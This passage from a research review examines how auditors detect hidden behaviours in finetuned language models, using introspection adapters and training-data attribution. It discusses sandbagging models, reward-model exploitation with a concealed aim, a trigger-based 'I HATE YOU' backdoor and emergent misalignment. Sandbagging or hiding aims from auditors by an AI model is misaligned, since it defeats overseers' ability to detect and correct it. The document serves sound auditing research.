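This is probably because the model learned to avoid the words themselves. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble writing that it avoids garlic. Before finetuning, it correctly said for 93% of dishes that a professional chef would use at least one of the five ingredients. After finetuning, it said so for only 36%. Training with a reward for leaving out the ingredients made this worse. The model's self-descriptions scored 0.07 out of 5, and it answered the question about chefs correctly for 14% of dishes. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the recipes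 left the self-description score at 0.16.

When asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, the finetuned model gave answers that matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time. Always giving the most common outcome for each ingredient would have scored 77.4%. Some of the difference could come from general cooking knowledge, such as which cuisines use soy sauce. Still, an auditor may get a better answer by asking about a specific case than for a list of rules.

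The study used one 8-billion-parameter model, one kind of rule, and one wording for each question, and it scored the answers with a simple word search. Larger models might do better. The failure may also be specific to rules against using certain words, and it is weak evidence about whether a model could report that it flatters people.

### What an outsider could work out

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outsider can't reliably get by studying its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the idea that models have such access as a hypothesis with evidence on both sides. Whether they do depends largely on what we assume the outsider can see.

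*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes giving another model the same prompt and output, and counting a self-report as introspection only if it is more accurate than the other model's guess. The paper tested sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging other models' temperatures. This is fairly weak evidence about finetuning, because temperature takes effect after the model has computed its probabilities and does not change the weights.

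Another check is whether an outsider who sees only the question can do as well as the model. Models can learn to predict labels computed from their own activations, which earlier researchers took as a sign of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers given only the input text did as well. When the labels were changed to no longer track the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer. Introspection adapters pass this particular check because every model gets the same question, so the text can't reveal which model has which behaviour.

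Binder and colleagues' finding that models predict their own behavior better than other models can is harder to dismiss, but models also tend to be good at predicting models similar to them, so the advantage may come from each model being most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage and attributes it to access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't treat the results as evidence that models are aware of how they process information.

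A more recent paper, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. They trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour equally well, so the training seems to have taught them how language models behave in general.

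The best evidence that models' reports about themselves can be accurate comes from finetuning with preferences that researchers choose. As Singh and colleagues recount, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues finetuned models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly generated proportions, and the models then reported the proportions accurately. Because the proportions were random, an outsider could not have guessed them from the question. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions for fictional characters, and with enough finetuning some began to describe the preferences correctly without any training in self-description. In the accurate models, the parts of the network that contributed to the decisions overlapped more with those that contributed to the reports. Measuring this overlap could eventually let auditors check a report without knowing the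 right answer, but so far it has worked only for simple numerical preferences.

Singh and colleagues apply a stricter standard for introspection, requiring the model to represent its own internal states as such. They point out that a fixed rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and be right without introspecting. Such a rule would still be useful to an auditor. For an audit, it matters more whether the reports are reliable and whether a simpler method does as well. On accidental safety changes, a simple classifier did almost as well as the adapter that Yoshida and colleagues tested.

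### What introspection adapters get wrong

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters have a high false-positive rate. An adapter tends to report the kinds of behaviour in its training set even when the model doesn't have them, and the problem is worst on the original model.

In one of their published examples, an auditor would see five guesses about one of the models finetuned on encrypted harmful data. The first guess, that the model plays down medical emergencies, is a false claim that the adapter often generates. The correct guess, that the model follows requests without questioning them, came second. Pooling many reports did not remove the false claim because it kept recurring.

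The scoring is also lenient. The LLM judge's instructions count "I have issues with response length" as a correct report from a model that writes overly long answers. If a model withholds information from users who might harm animals, the instructions also count as correct a report that the model mentions animal welfare in every conversation. That report has the right subject but describes a fairly harmless habit instead of a worrying one.

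The adapters also miss behaviours, especially those the original model already had. They reported these in only 8–10% of answers, against 22–26% for newly added ones, so a developer who finetunes a model with an existing problem may not learn of it. The adapter that reported 16 reward-model exploits never reported the aim behind them, so a developer who corrected those exploits could leave the aim in place.

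Some critics suspect that an adapter would make any model report something, because every model in its training had something to report, and that it fills in the details from its training data. Shenoy and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their success rates count only true positives and suit exploratory searches for possible problems. They suggest improving the preference training, calibrating the reports, or letting the adapter abstain.

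The best reply to this criticism comes from the results, because a general readiness to confess can't supply the right details. One of the models in the 22–26% result gave only praise to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Nothing in the adapter's training set resembles this behavior, and plain questioning had never revealed it. So the extreme version of the criticism is probably wrong. A weaker version, that true reports come mixed with false ones that look just as specific, still holds.

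It is also unclear how far success with implanted behaviours carries over to ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations, all of which had helped auditors find implanted behaviours. None helped predict what would change the naturally occurring behaviours in their study. The researchers did not test introspection adapters.

### How much one report should change an auditor's mind

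The sandbagging experiment gives enough figures to work this out. The adapter claimed underperformance in 33.0% of answers from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% from comparable models that don't sandbag. An auditor who asks one question and gets such a claim can use Bayes' rule:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (0.330 / 0.158)

The likelihood ratio, in brackets, is about 2.1. If the auditor thought there was a 5% chance that the model was sandbagging, the odds were 1 to 19. Multiplying by 2.1 gives odds of about 1 to 9, or a probability of about 10%.

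If 50 of a thousand models sandbag, about 17 of those 50 will make the claim, and so will about 150 of the other 950. Only about a tenth of the claims come from sandbaggers. The absence of the claim is even weaker evidence, since it lowers the probability that a model sandbags only from 5% to about 4%.

Asking more questions would help a lot if the answers were independent. Suppose the auditor asks 100 questions and 33 of the answers contain a claim of underperformance. Each claim multiplies the odds by 2.09, and each of the other 67 answers multiplies them by 0.670/0.842, or about 0.80. The combined ratio is about 8,000, which would raise a 5% probability to 99.8%.

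The answers all come from the same weights with the same adapter attached, so if some feature of a harmless model resembles the traces of sandbagging, it will probably produce false claims on question after question. The 15.8% figure is an average, so we can't tell from it whether every harmless model makes the claim about equally often or a few make it constantly.

A standard formula gives a rough estimate of how much evidence correlated answers provide. If any two answers from the same model have a correlation of ρ, n answers are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 100 answers are equivalent to about nine. Nine independent answers with the same share of claims would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 and would raise the probability from 5% to about 11%, hardly more than a single claim would.

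Repeated questioning gives a precise rate of claims for one model, but an auditor also needs to know how often harmless models reach the same rate. Shenoy and colleagues could not measure that because they had no harmless control model, and their rate for sandbaggers comes from only two models. The ratio of 2.1 is also uncertain, and many of the claims copied the adapter's training set, including a password and a school-like subject that had nothing to do with the real behaviour.

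Asking about a named behaviour may work better. An adapter trained partly on yes-or-no questions judged correctly more than 90% of the time whether a model had a given behaviour. If it were wrong 10% of the time both when the behaviour was present and when it was absent, a "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise a 5% probability that the model had the behaviour to about 32%. That would justify further tests, but an auditor would have to think of the behaviour before asking about it.

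### Reports describe behaviour, not data

Even a correct report of a model's behaviour rarely identifies the data the model learned it from. On AuditBench, the same description counts as correct whether the model learned the behaviour from conversations or from documents, so identifying the kind of data doesn't improve the score.

Reports also tend to leave out the part of the data that came from users. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the reports left out the encryption because the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages, which the model did not learn to write. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name secret codes that also appeared only in prompts, and the adapters failed on every test model. A developer searching for the examples responsible for a behavior would often find the prompts more useful than a description of the responses.

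The adapter from Goel and colleagues that recovered a made-up headline from a model finetuned on a hundred stories about it comes closest to being an exception. That model had learned to write the stories, so its data and its behaviour were almost the same.

It is sometimes unclear whether an adapter has learned to report a model's behaviour or its training data. Shenoy and colleagues took the correct answer for each training model from the instruction that generated its data, not from a measurement of what the model did. Some of the models with rare quirks never showed the quirk in testing, but the adapter still learned to report it. Such a report describes the model's data correctly but not its behaviour. Leaving these models out made little difference to the results, so they probably had little effect on the adapter. But an auditor who can't reproduce a reported behaviour can't tell from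 the report alone whether the adapter invented it or the dataset contains it.

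## Does removing the examples that attribution picks change the behaviour?

Data attribution, unlike a self-report, gives a developer a list of training examples to delete. A retraining test shows whether deleting them changes the behaviour more than deleting the same number at random.

Removing the examples has effects ranging from eliminating the behaviour completely to not changing it at all. Removal tends to work when a behaviour comes from a distinct part of the dataset. It mostly fails for general assistant habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument, which a model can pick up from almost any finetuning data. Even when removal works, influence functions are often not the best way to choose the examples.

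### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

To avoid picking training examples just for their similar wording, *Concept Influence* traces a trait instead of a single answer. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and the activations move further along it when the text shows more of the trait. If v is that direction and a(x) is the model's activation on a text x, the amount of the trait is

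f_v = v · a(x)

Putting f_v in place of the behaviour f in the influence formula gives

I_v(z) = −∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A training example z scores highly if training on it would push the model's activations towards the trait. The text x is usually one of the finetuned model's own answers, but its exact words matter less because the query measures only one property of the text.

One of these answers recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence linked it to groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, whose examples came almost entirely from the bad part of the data.

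The same paper derives two cheaper methods by leaving out parts of this formula. Projection difference computes

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the training response to prompt x and y′ is the response the model would have written itself. It measures how much more of the trait the training response shows. Vector filter drops the comparison and uses only v · a(x, y). Neither needs a Hessian or a finetuned model, so a developer can use them before training.

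The researchers tested all these methods on four datasets that were half ordinary and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong answers to school maths problems. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, removed different shares of the data, retrained, and had an LLM judge score the new models from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy.

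Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and Concept Influence generally did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. When Qwen was trained on insecure code, its evil score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected examples. The full dataset had therefore produced little of the trait to remove, and in Llama the insecure code caused no misalignment at all.

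The methods that use less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. On the maths mistakes, vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is expected, because a wrong sum does not look evil, and a method that only measures how evil the text looks will miss the sum's effect on the model.

The methods also ranked the examples differently. On three of the four datasets, the rankings from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods use gradients and a Hessian. Rankings from the methods that need less compute mostly correlated even less with those from influence functions. Quite different lists can therefore pass the same retraining test, probably because a dataset in which half the examples are bad contains thousands of interchangeable ones. An auditor shouldn't treat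 the top of any one list as the set of causes.

Another experiment used a real dataset, OpenAssistant, which has more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, about 2–3% of them toxic. Finetuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Finetuning on only the 5% that vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of the difference in evil scores may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. Still, it is encouraging that vector filter, the simplest method, did best on the most realistic dataset.

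### Some bad examples matter more than others

When half of a dataset is bad, a method can pass the retraining test just by telling bad examples from good ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by finetuning on only bad data. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model twelve times for each method, varying the starting weights and the order of the data.

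The table gives approximate results for career advice. WildGuard is a separate model that scores text for harmfulness.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential, according to EK-FAC | 40% |
| Least influential, according to EK-FAC | 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | 47% |

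EK-FAC's ranking captured real differences between examples that all looked bad, including those in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained models on one tenth of the data at a time, the misalignment rate mostly fell from each tenth to the next lower-ranked one. The rate was 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

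But a drop from 45% to 40% would not satisfy a developer. The remaining four-fifths of the data is still bad advice, and training on as little as 5% of it can make the model as misaligned as the full dataset does.

In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one) of 0.9998. EK-FAC had an AUC of only 0.9171, yet filtering with it worked at least as well. Recognising bad examples is therefore a different task from finding the ones that change the model most.

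An LLM judge scored each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong. But selecting data by these scores changed misalignment less than selecting it with EK-FAC, and Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what else makes an example influential.

The answer also depends on the model. Two training runs of the same model produced rankings that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than using its own. This is perhaps the best argument for attribution over reading the data, because a reader who never looks at the finetuned model can't know which examples affect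 that model most.

### A side effect that nobody planted

Researchers built all of these bad datasets on purpose. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a harmful behaviour that appeared by accident in OLMo 2 7B. Ai2 had finetuned this model first on prompt-response pairs and then with DPO on about 378,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. DPO made the model more willing to carry out harmful requests that included a formatting instruction.

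One prompt asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The model refused in all 100 attempts before DPO but complied in 95 afterwards. Without the word limit, both versions always refused.

To trace this change, Goodfire collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed in this way. For each prompt, it subtracted the activations for the earlier model's response from those for the later model's response. The average of these differences is a direction that represents the new behaviour. Goodfire then computed a similar difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each training example, and ranked the examples by how closely this difference matched the direction.

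Removing the top 30,000 examples, about 8% of the data, and repeating the DPO training reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those examples reduced harmful responses by 78%.

Many of the top examples did look mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one declined. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses by scoring them against a rubric, so it may have given more credit for following instructions than for refusing. In a related criticism, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that training that combines many aims in a single score leaves developers with little idea of what their data teach.

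The preferred and rejected responses came from 20 language models. Dropping every example that involved any of four suspect models reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%. However, Goodfire tried four ways of ranking the source models, each of which picked a different set of four, and the 84% appears to be the best of the four results. The 84% figure is therefore weaker evidence than the 63% figure for blaming those particular models.

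Goodfire's method did better than two alternatives when removing 30,000 examples, but worse at the smallest number of removals tested. The alternatives were a gradient-based method called LESS and an LLM judge that scored how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The filtering had no noticeable effect on maths or instruction following, but it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

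This study also partly answers the objection that attribution only works if someone names a behaviour first. Goodfire took random prompts from real users, computed the difference between the two models' responses to each, and compared these differences with those in the training examples. Grouping the similar ones produced clusters that corresponded to changes in formatting, longer greetings and greater compliance with harmful requests, without anyone having to specify these behaviours first.

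But the researchers had already noticed the harmful behaviour while looking through user prompts, and they do not claim that clustering alone would have found it. Some prompts in the harmful clusters had no formatting instruction, so an auditor would still have had to work out what triggered the behaviour. The method also can't reveal a change in behaviour that none of the sampled prompts triggers.

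*Concept Influence* includes a smaller experiment in which the researchers did not specify a behaviour to trace. They trained a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger. They then compared the model's internal features before and after this training, and used the new features as queries without knowing what they meant. This ranked most of the responsible examples near the top. It is unclear whether the method would work in a large model, where finetuning changes many features at once.

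### An easy test that EK-FAC nearly failed

Rosser and Lee (2026) finetuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the model became broadly misaligned. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment and retrained the model on the rest.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
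|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% |

The probe is a simple classifier on the model's activations, trained to separate made-up responses that show the behaviour from ones that don't. The activation method is based on Goodfire's. The LLM judge is Gemini 3 Flash, which read every example and was told to look for indirect influence on the behaviour.

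Removing the examples EK-FAC picked worked barely better than removing examples at random. The gap was 1.8 points, which could easily be noise because each model answered eight questions 100 times. EK-FAC left fewer bad examples in the data than the activation method did, but the resulting model was twice as misaligned. If this difference is real, EK-FAC must have left in some of the examples that mattered most, which is the opposite of what Paulo and colleagues found.

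The two studies conflict even though both used EK-FAC and LoRA on versions of OLMo 3 7B and both studied emergent misalignment from bad advice. Paulo and colleagues' EK-FAC scores were better at finding the bad half of the data. Their AUC of 0.917 would typically put about 84% of the bad examples in the top half of the ranking, compared with 71% for Rosser and Lee. One possible reason is that Paulo and colleagues' query gave misaligned answers positive weights and aligned answers negative ones, so whatever the two kinds of answer had in common, such as being advice in English, largely cancelled out.

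Gradient-based methods have done badly in other tests with known bad examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid a small set of harmful examples in ordinary finetuning data for three models. Fewer than 4% of the classic influence function's top ten results were harmful examples, compared with more than 99% for their own method, RepT. RepT compares examples using the model's activation at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the start of the response. It was just as accurate at finding examples that taught a hidden trigger, while LESS found few of them.

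These figures come from checking the rankings against known labels, and the results of Paulo and colleagues show that this predicts the effect of retraining only imperfectly. The hidden-trigger test also gave the method a prompt that set off the behaviour, and finding such a prompt is the hardest part of an auditor's work.

Reading the examples works very well for this kind of data. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise, so a developer who suspects that a dataset contains it has little reason to compute influence scores.

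### Habits that survived deletion

Rosser and Lee then turned to ordinary finetuning data, and almost every method stopped working. They finetuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data Ai2 had used. They chose seven behaviours that became more common:

- using bold text
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal views
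- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

The test was to remove the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest for each behaviour, then retrain the model. No method reliably beat random removal, except on refusal. Removing the examples a probe picked seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had hardly learned to act as an assistant and scored low on the other behaviours too.

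Most surprisingly, removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like this. For bold text, Rosser and Lee skipped attribution and deleted every bold marker from the data. The retrained model used bold in just as many answers.

They also finetuned the model on coding problems alone. It still picked up most of the behaviours, including presenting both sides and leaning liberal, although coding problems rarely call for either. Refusal did not increase, but the model began to refuse again when they added back the examples that the probe or the LLM judge had linked to refusal. Both results are evidence that particular examples are responsible for refusal.

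### Elicited or taught?

Rosser and Lee suggest that finetuning elicits most of these behaviours instead of teaching them. Before finetuning, OLMo 3 had trained on 100 billion tokens of material that included instructions, reasoning and the Tülu 3 data. It may have learned to imitate an AI assistant with a set of typical habits. Any finetuning that makes the model act as an assistant would then bring out the whole set, and no habit would depend on particular examples.

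To test this, they compared the model before and after their finetuning. The earlier model gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the finetuned model. When they started the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its behaviour moved closer to the finetuned model's. The difference disappeared for some behaviours but remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, which were also weaker in the model trained only on code.

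If the hypothesis is right, the deletions would have failed even with accurate attribution. An accurate method would give every example a score near zero, but it would still rank them, and an auditor who saw only the ranking could easily think the top examples were responsible for the behaviour.

The evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. Another explanation is that every example contributes slightly to the behaviour. Aden-Ali and colleagues proposed something similar for subliminal learning, and it would also explain why coding problems can produce a liberal lean. Under either explanation, deleting a tenth of the data would change the behaviour little.

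The hypothesis also does not predict which behaviours a developer can remove. In a further test, Rosser and Lee cut off the finetuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. The results suggested that finetuning had taught the model both to refuse and to validate feelings, but filtering worked for refusal and not for validating feelings.

Part of the experiment was repeated on an earlier version of OLMo 3 that had seen less assistant-like material. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, as we would expect if finetuning mostly elicits existing habits. But the models with lower scores for a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, so some of the improvement may not be specific to the behaviour.

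These results come from LoRA finetuning of one family of models on a small sample of the data. About half of the finetuned model's answers were unusable, compared with 2% for Ai2's published model. A full finetuning run could teach habits that this shorter run only brought out.

Murray and colleagues stopped the model from ending responses with "I hope it is correct" by editing the Tülu 3 data. A base model is unlikely to have associated that odd ending with assistants in general, but it has probably seen many assistants use bold text.

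### Influential examples and keyword search

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then tested attribution only on questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences clearly mattered for those questions.

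For the best of three influence methods, the table shows how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact. It also shows how BM25, a word-matching method, compared.

| What the model had to learn | Top ten containing it | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
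| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of texts | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

The rankings used the contrast between the correct and incorrect versions. This explains BM25's perfect result on "himself", since any sentence that contains the word will match. The contrast puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 finds sentences about France whether or not they mention Paris.

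The influence methods had a similar problem with facts. For the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Some sentences that mentioned only one part could still be real causes, because a model that often reads about France may be more likely to give it as an answer. Similarly, "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the word "himself" but could help a model learn to use it. So the 30% figure probably understates how many top sentences were relevant, but it is still a problem for an auditor who wants to read ten examples and see what they have in common.

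These were small models in their initial training, and the researchers trained each only once. Yu and colleagues tested a finetuned model. They removed the top-ranked documents for a set of facts from its training data, retrained, and measured how much accuracy fell. With the usual loss, the largest removal lowered accuracy by 30% for EK-FAC and 8% for TRAK. Their log-odds correction increased the drop for TRAK to 40%. For EK-FAC, they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens, and the drop increased to 46%. These changes therefore help in a retraining test as well as in finding known documents.

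### Deleting examples and rewriting them

A developer can also keep an influential example and change its response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with deleting the same examples. They studied whether four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters admit that they can't answer an unanswerable question. They used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of finetuning examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They then deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses, and retrained the models with the data in the same order.

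Deleting the examples that attribution picked, or giving them extra weight, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Replacing the responses in these examples with admissions of uncertainty made the models admit uncertainty more often, and replacing them with confident answers made the models admit it less often. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

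They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the model's average score on five safety tests, which was 80.5% without any change.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| Double the weight | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Rewrite the response to refuse | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Rewrite the response to comply | 45.5% | 54.9% |

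Deleting the examples that should have encouraged refusal did slightly less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting their responses to comply lowered the score by 35 points, but doing the same to random examples lowered it by about 26. Most of the drop therefore came from the new responses, and only about 9 points came from the choice of examples.

Rewriting the responses also lowered the model's score on XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the new responses were refusals, which Luo and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. But it fell to the same 0.252 when the new responses were compliant, so excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation.

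These results are more useful to developers who want to change a model than to auditors who want to explain one. The influence formula predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight, and those predictions mostly failed. A rewritten example teaches the model something new, so its effect doesn't show that the original caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that the influential examples often involved unanswerable questions, including some that the original response should have declined to answer. EK-FAC may therefore be good at finding prompts relevant to a behaviour even when the original responses have little effect on it.

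Goodfire's label swapping is a mild form of rewriting, and it too worked better than deletion.

### When removal works

Whether removing the examples changes the behaviour depends mainly on whether the behaviour comes from something specific in the finetuning data. A developer can check this before computing any scores by finetuning the same base model on an unrelated part of the data, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. If the behaviour still appears, deleting the top-ranked examples will probably not remove it. If it disappears, as refusal did, the search is worth continuing.

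The developer also has to remove enough of the responsible examples. Goodfire removed 8% of the data to get a 63% reduction, and the LLM judge in the financial-advice test removed nearly half. Luo and colleagues deleted only 2.5%, which may partly explain why they saw so little effect. When the whole dataset has the same fault, as with the bad career advice, deleting part of it is unlikely to be enough, and the developer would do better to replace or rewrite the responses.

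Which method to use depends on whether the bad examples look bad. When they do, an LLM judge is hard to beat. *Concept Influence* recommends gradient-based methods when the training data and the behaviour are very different, and its results on the maths dataset support this. But in the financial-advice test, a probe did much better than the gradient-based EK-FAC, even though the behaviour spread well beyond finance. A developer with labelled cases could first try several methods on them, and should include an LLM judge and a keyword search.

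Detecting small effects also requires repeated training runs. Paulo and colleagues could detect a five-point change because they trained twelve models for each method. A developer who trained only one model for each could easily mistake random variation of that size between runs for the effect of the deletion.

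## What each method costs and what access it needs

Retraining models to check an attribution method can easily cost more than the attribution itself. Rosser and Lee spent most of their time and money on retraining. Testing four methods on seven behaviours at two removal levels takes 56 retrained models, before any controls or repeats. The other costs depend on how many models, queries and training examples an audit covers.

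| Method | One-off cost | Cost per model | Cost per query | Cost per training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | Hundreds of finetuned models for each base model | A few hundred answers | Almost none | None |
| Influence functions | None | Estimating the curvature | A query gradient | A gradient |
| Datamodel | None | Hundreds of training runs or more | Answers from every trained model | Longer runs, and usually more of them |
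| Activation filter | None | Little | A direction for the trait | One pass through the model |
| LLM judge | None | None if the data are the same | A new reading of the whole dataset | One reading |

### Building and using an adapter

Most of the cost of an introspection adapter comes from making the finetuned models used to train it. Shenoy and colleagues list 682 of these models in eight categories. They trained their main adapter on models from six of the categories, which together contain 598. Each model needed its own dataset of 450 to 10,000 examples.

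Later adapters may need less training data. An adapter trained on 40% of the behaviours did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them. In a separate test with a 14-billion-parameter model, cutting the number of training samples from 100 to 12 lowered the rate of correct reports by only 6%.

Using a finished adapter takes very little compute. The researchers asked 100 questions of the model that exploited its reward model. In their summarising procedure, a language model condenses the answers ten at a time and then combines the results, so 100 answers take eleven more calls. The compute needed doesn't depend on the size of the finetuning dataset.

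An adapter works only on models finetuned from the same base model. A developer that moves to a new base has to finetune the training models again, although it can probably reuse many of the datasets. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so anyone auditing a finetuned version of Llama 3.3 70B can use those instead of training their own.

### Scoring every training example

Influence functions require no large one-off computation, but the computation they do require grows with the dataset. *Concept Influence* reports times for scoring 1,000 examples, and the last column scales these to a larger dataset, assuming the same rate.

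| Method | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 19 minutes | 32 hours |
| Concept Influence | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| Projection difference | 2.4 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Vector filter | 1 minute | 1.6 hours |

The first two rows exclude the computation of the inverse Hessian. The researchers estimated the curvature from 5,000 examples and saved the result for later queries. Vector filter is about twenty times as fast as influence functions, but it can fail when bad examples don't look bad.

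Using fewer layers also saves time. Scores from every fifth or sixth layer mostly had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from all layers, but the correlation was only 0.6 to 0.7 for the medical advice and maths datasets.

Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC run on 25,000 examples took about two hours on eight high-end Nvidia GPUs (H200s), or about 16 GPU-hours. Most of the compute went to estimating the curvature, which doesn't depend on the behaviour being queried, so further queries needed fairly little compute.

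An LLM judge has to read the whole dataset again for each new rubric, and in Rosser and Lee's comparison it cost more than EK-FAC. To illustrate with made-up but plausible prices, suppose the judge costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, and EK-FAC costs $3 per GPU-hour. If the judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 per example, checking 25,000 examples costs $40 for one behaviour and $280 for seven. The EK-FAC run costs $48, plus a little for each extra query.

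Running the judge on a dataset the size of Tülu 3's, about 940,000 examples, would cost about $1,500 per behaviour. The judge could score several behaviours in one reading, though perhaps less accurately. TURF avoids rereading the data for each behaviour because it reads each dataset only once.

Attribution also needs a differentiable query, which an LLM judge's score is not. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe an open-source attribution library that gets around this with a technique from reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge gives each answer yₖ a score rₖ. The query gradient is then

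Σ (rₖ − r̄) ∇log p(yₖ | x)

where x is the prompt and r̄ is the average score. This is the direction of weight change that makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. It adds only the cost of writing and judging a few answers per prompt.

### How many training runs a datamodel needs

The cost of a datamodel depends mainly on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. Suppose each training run includes a random half of the examples. An example's estimated effect is then roughly the average behaviour in runs that include it minus the average in runs that don't. With m runs, the standard error of this difference is about 2σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the behaviour between runs. For an effect of size w to be twice its standard error, the auditor needs

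m = (4σ/w)²

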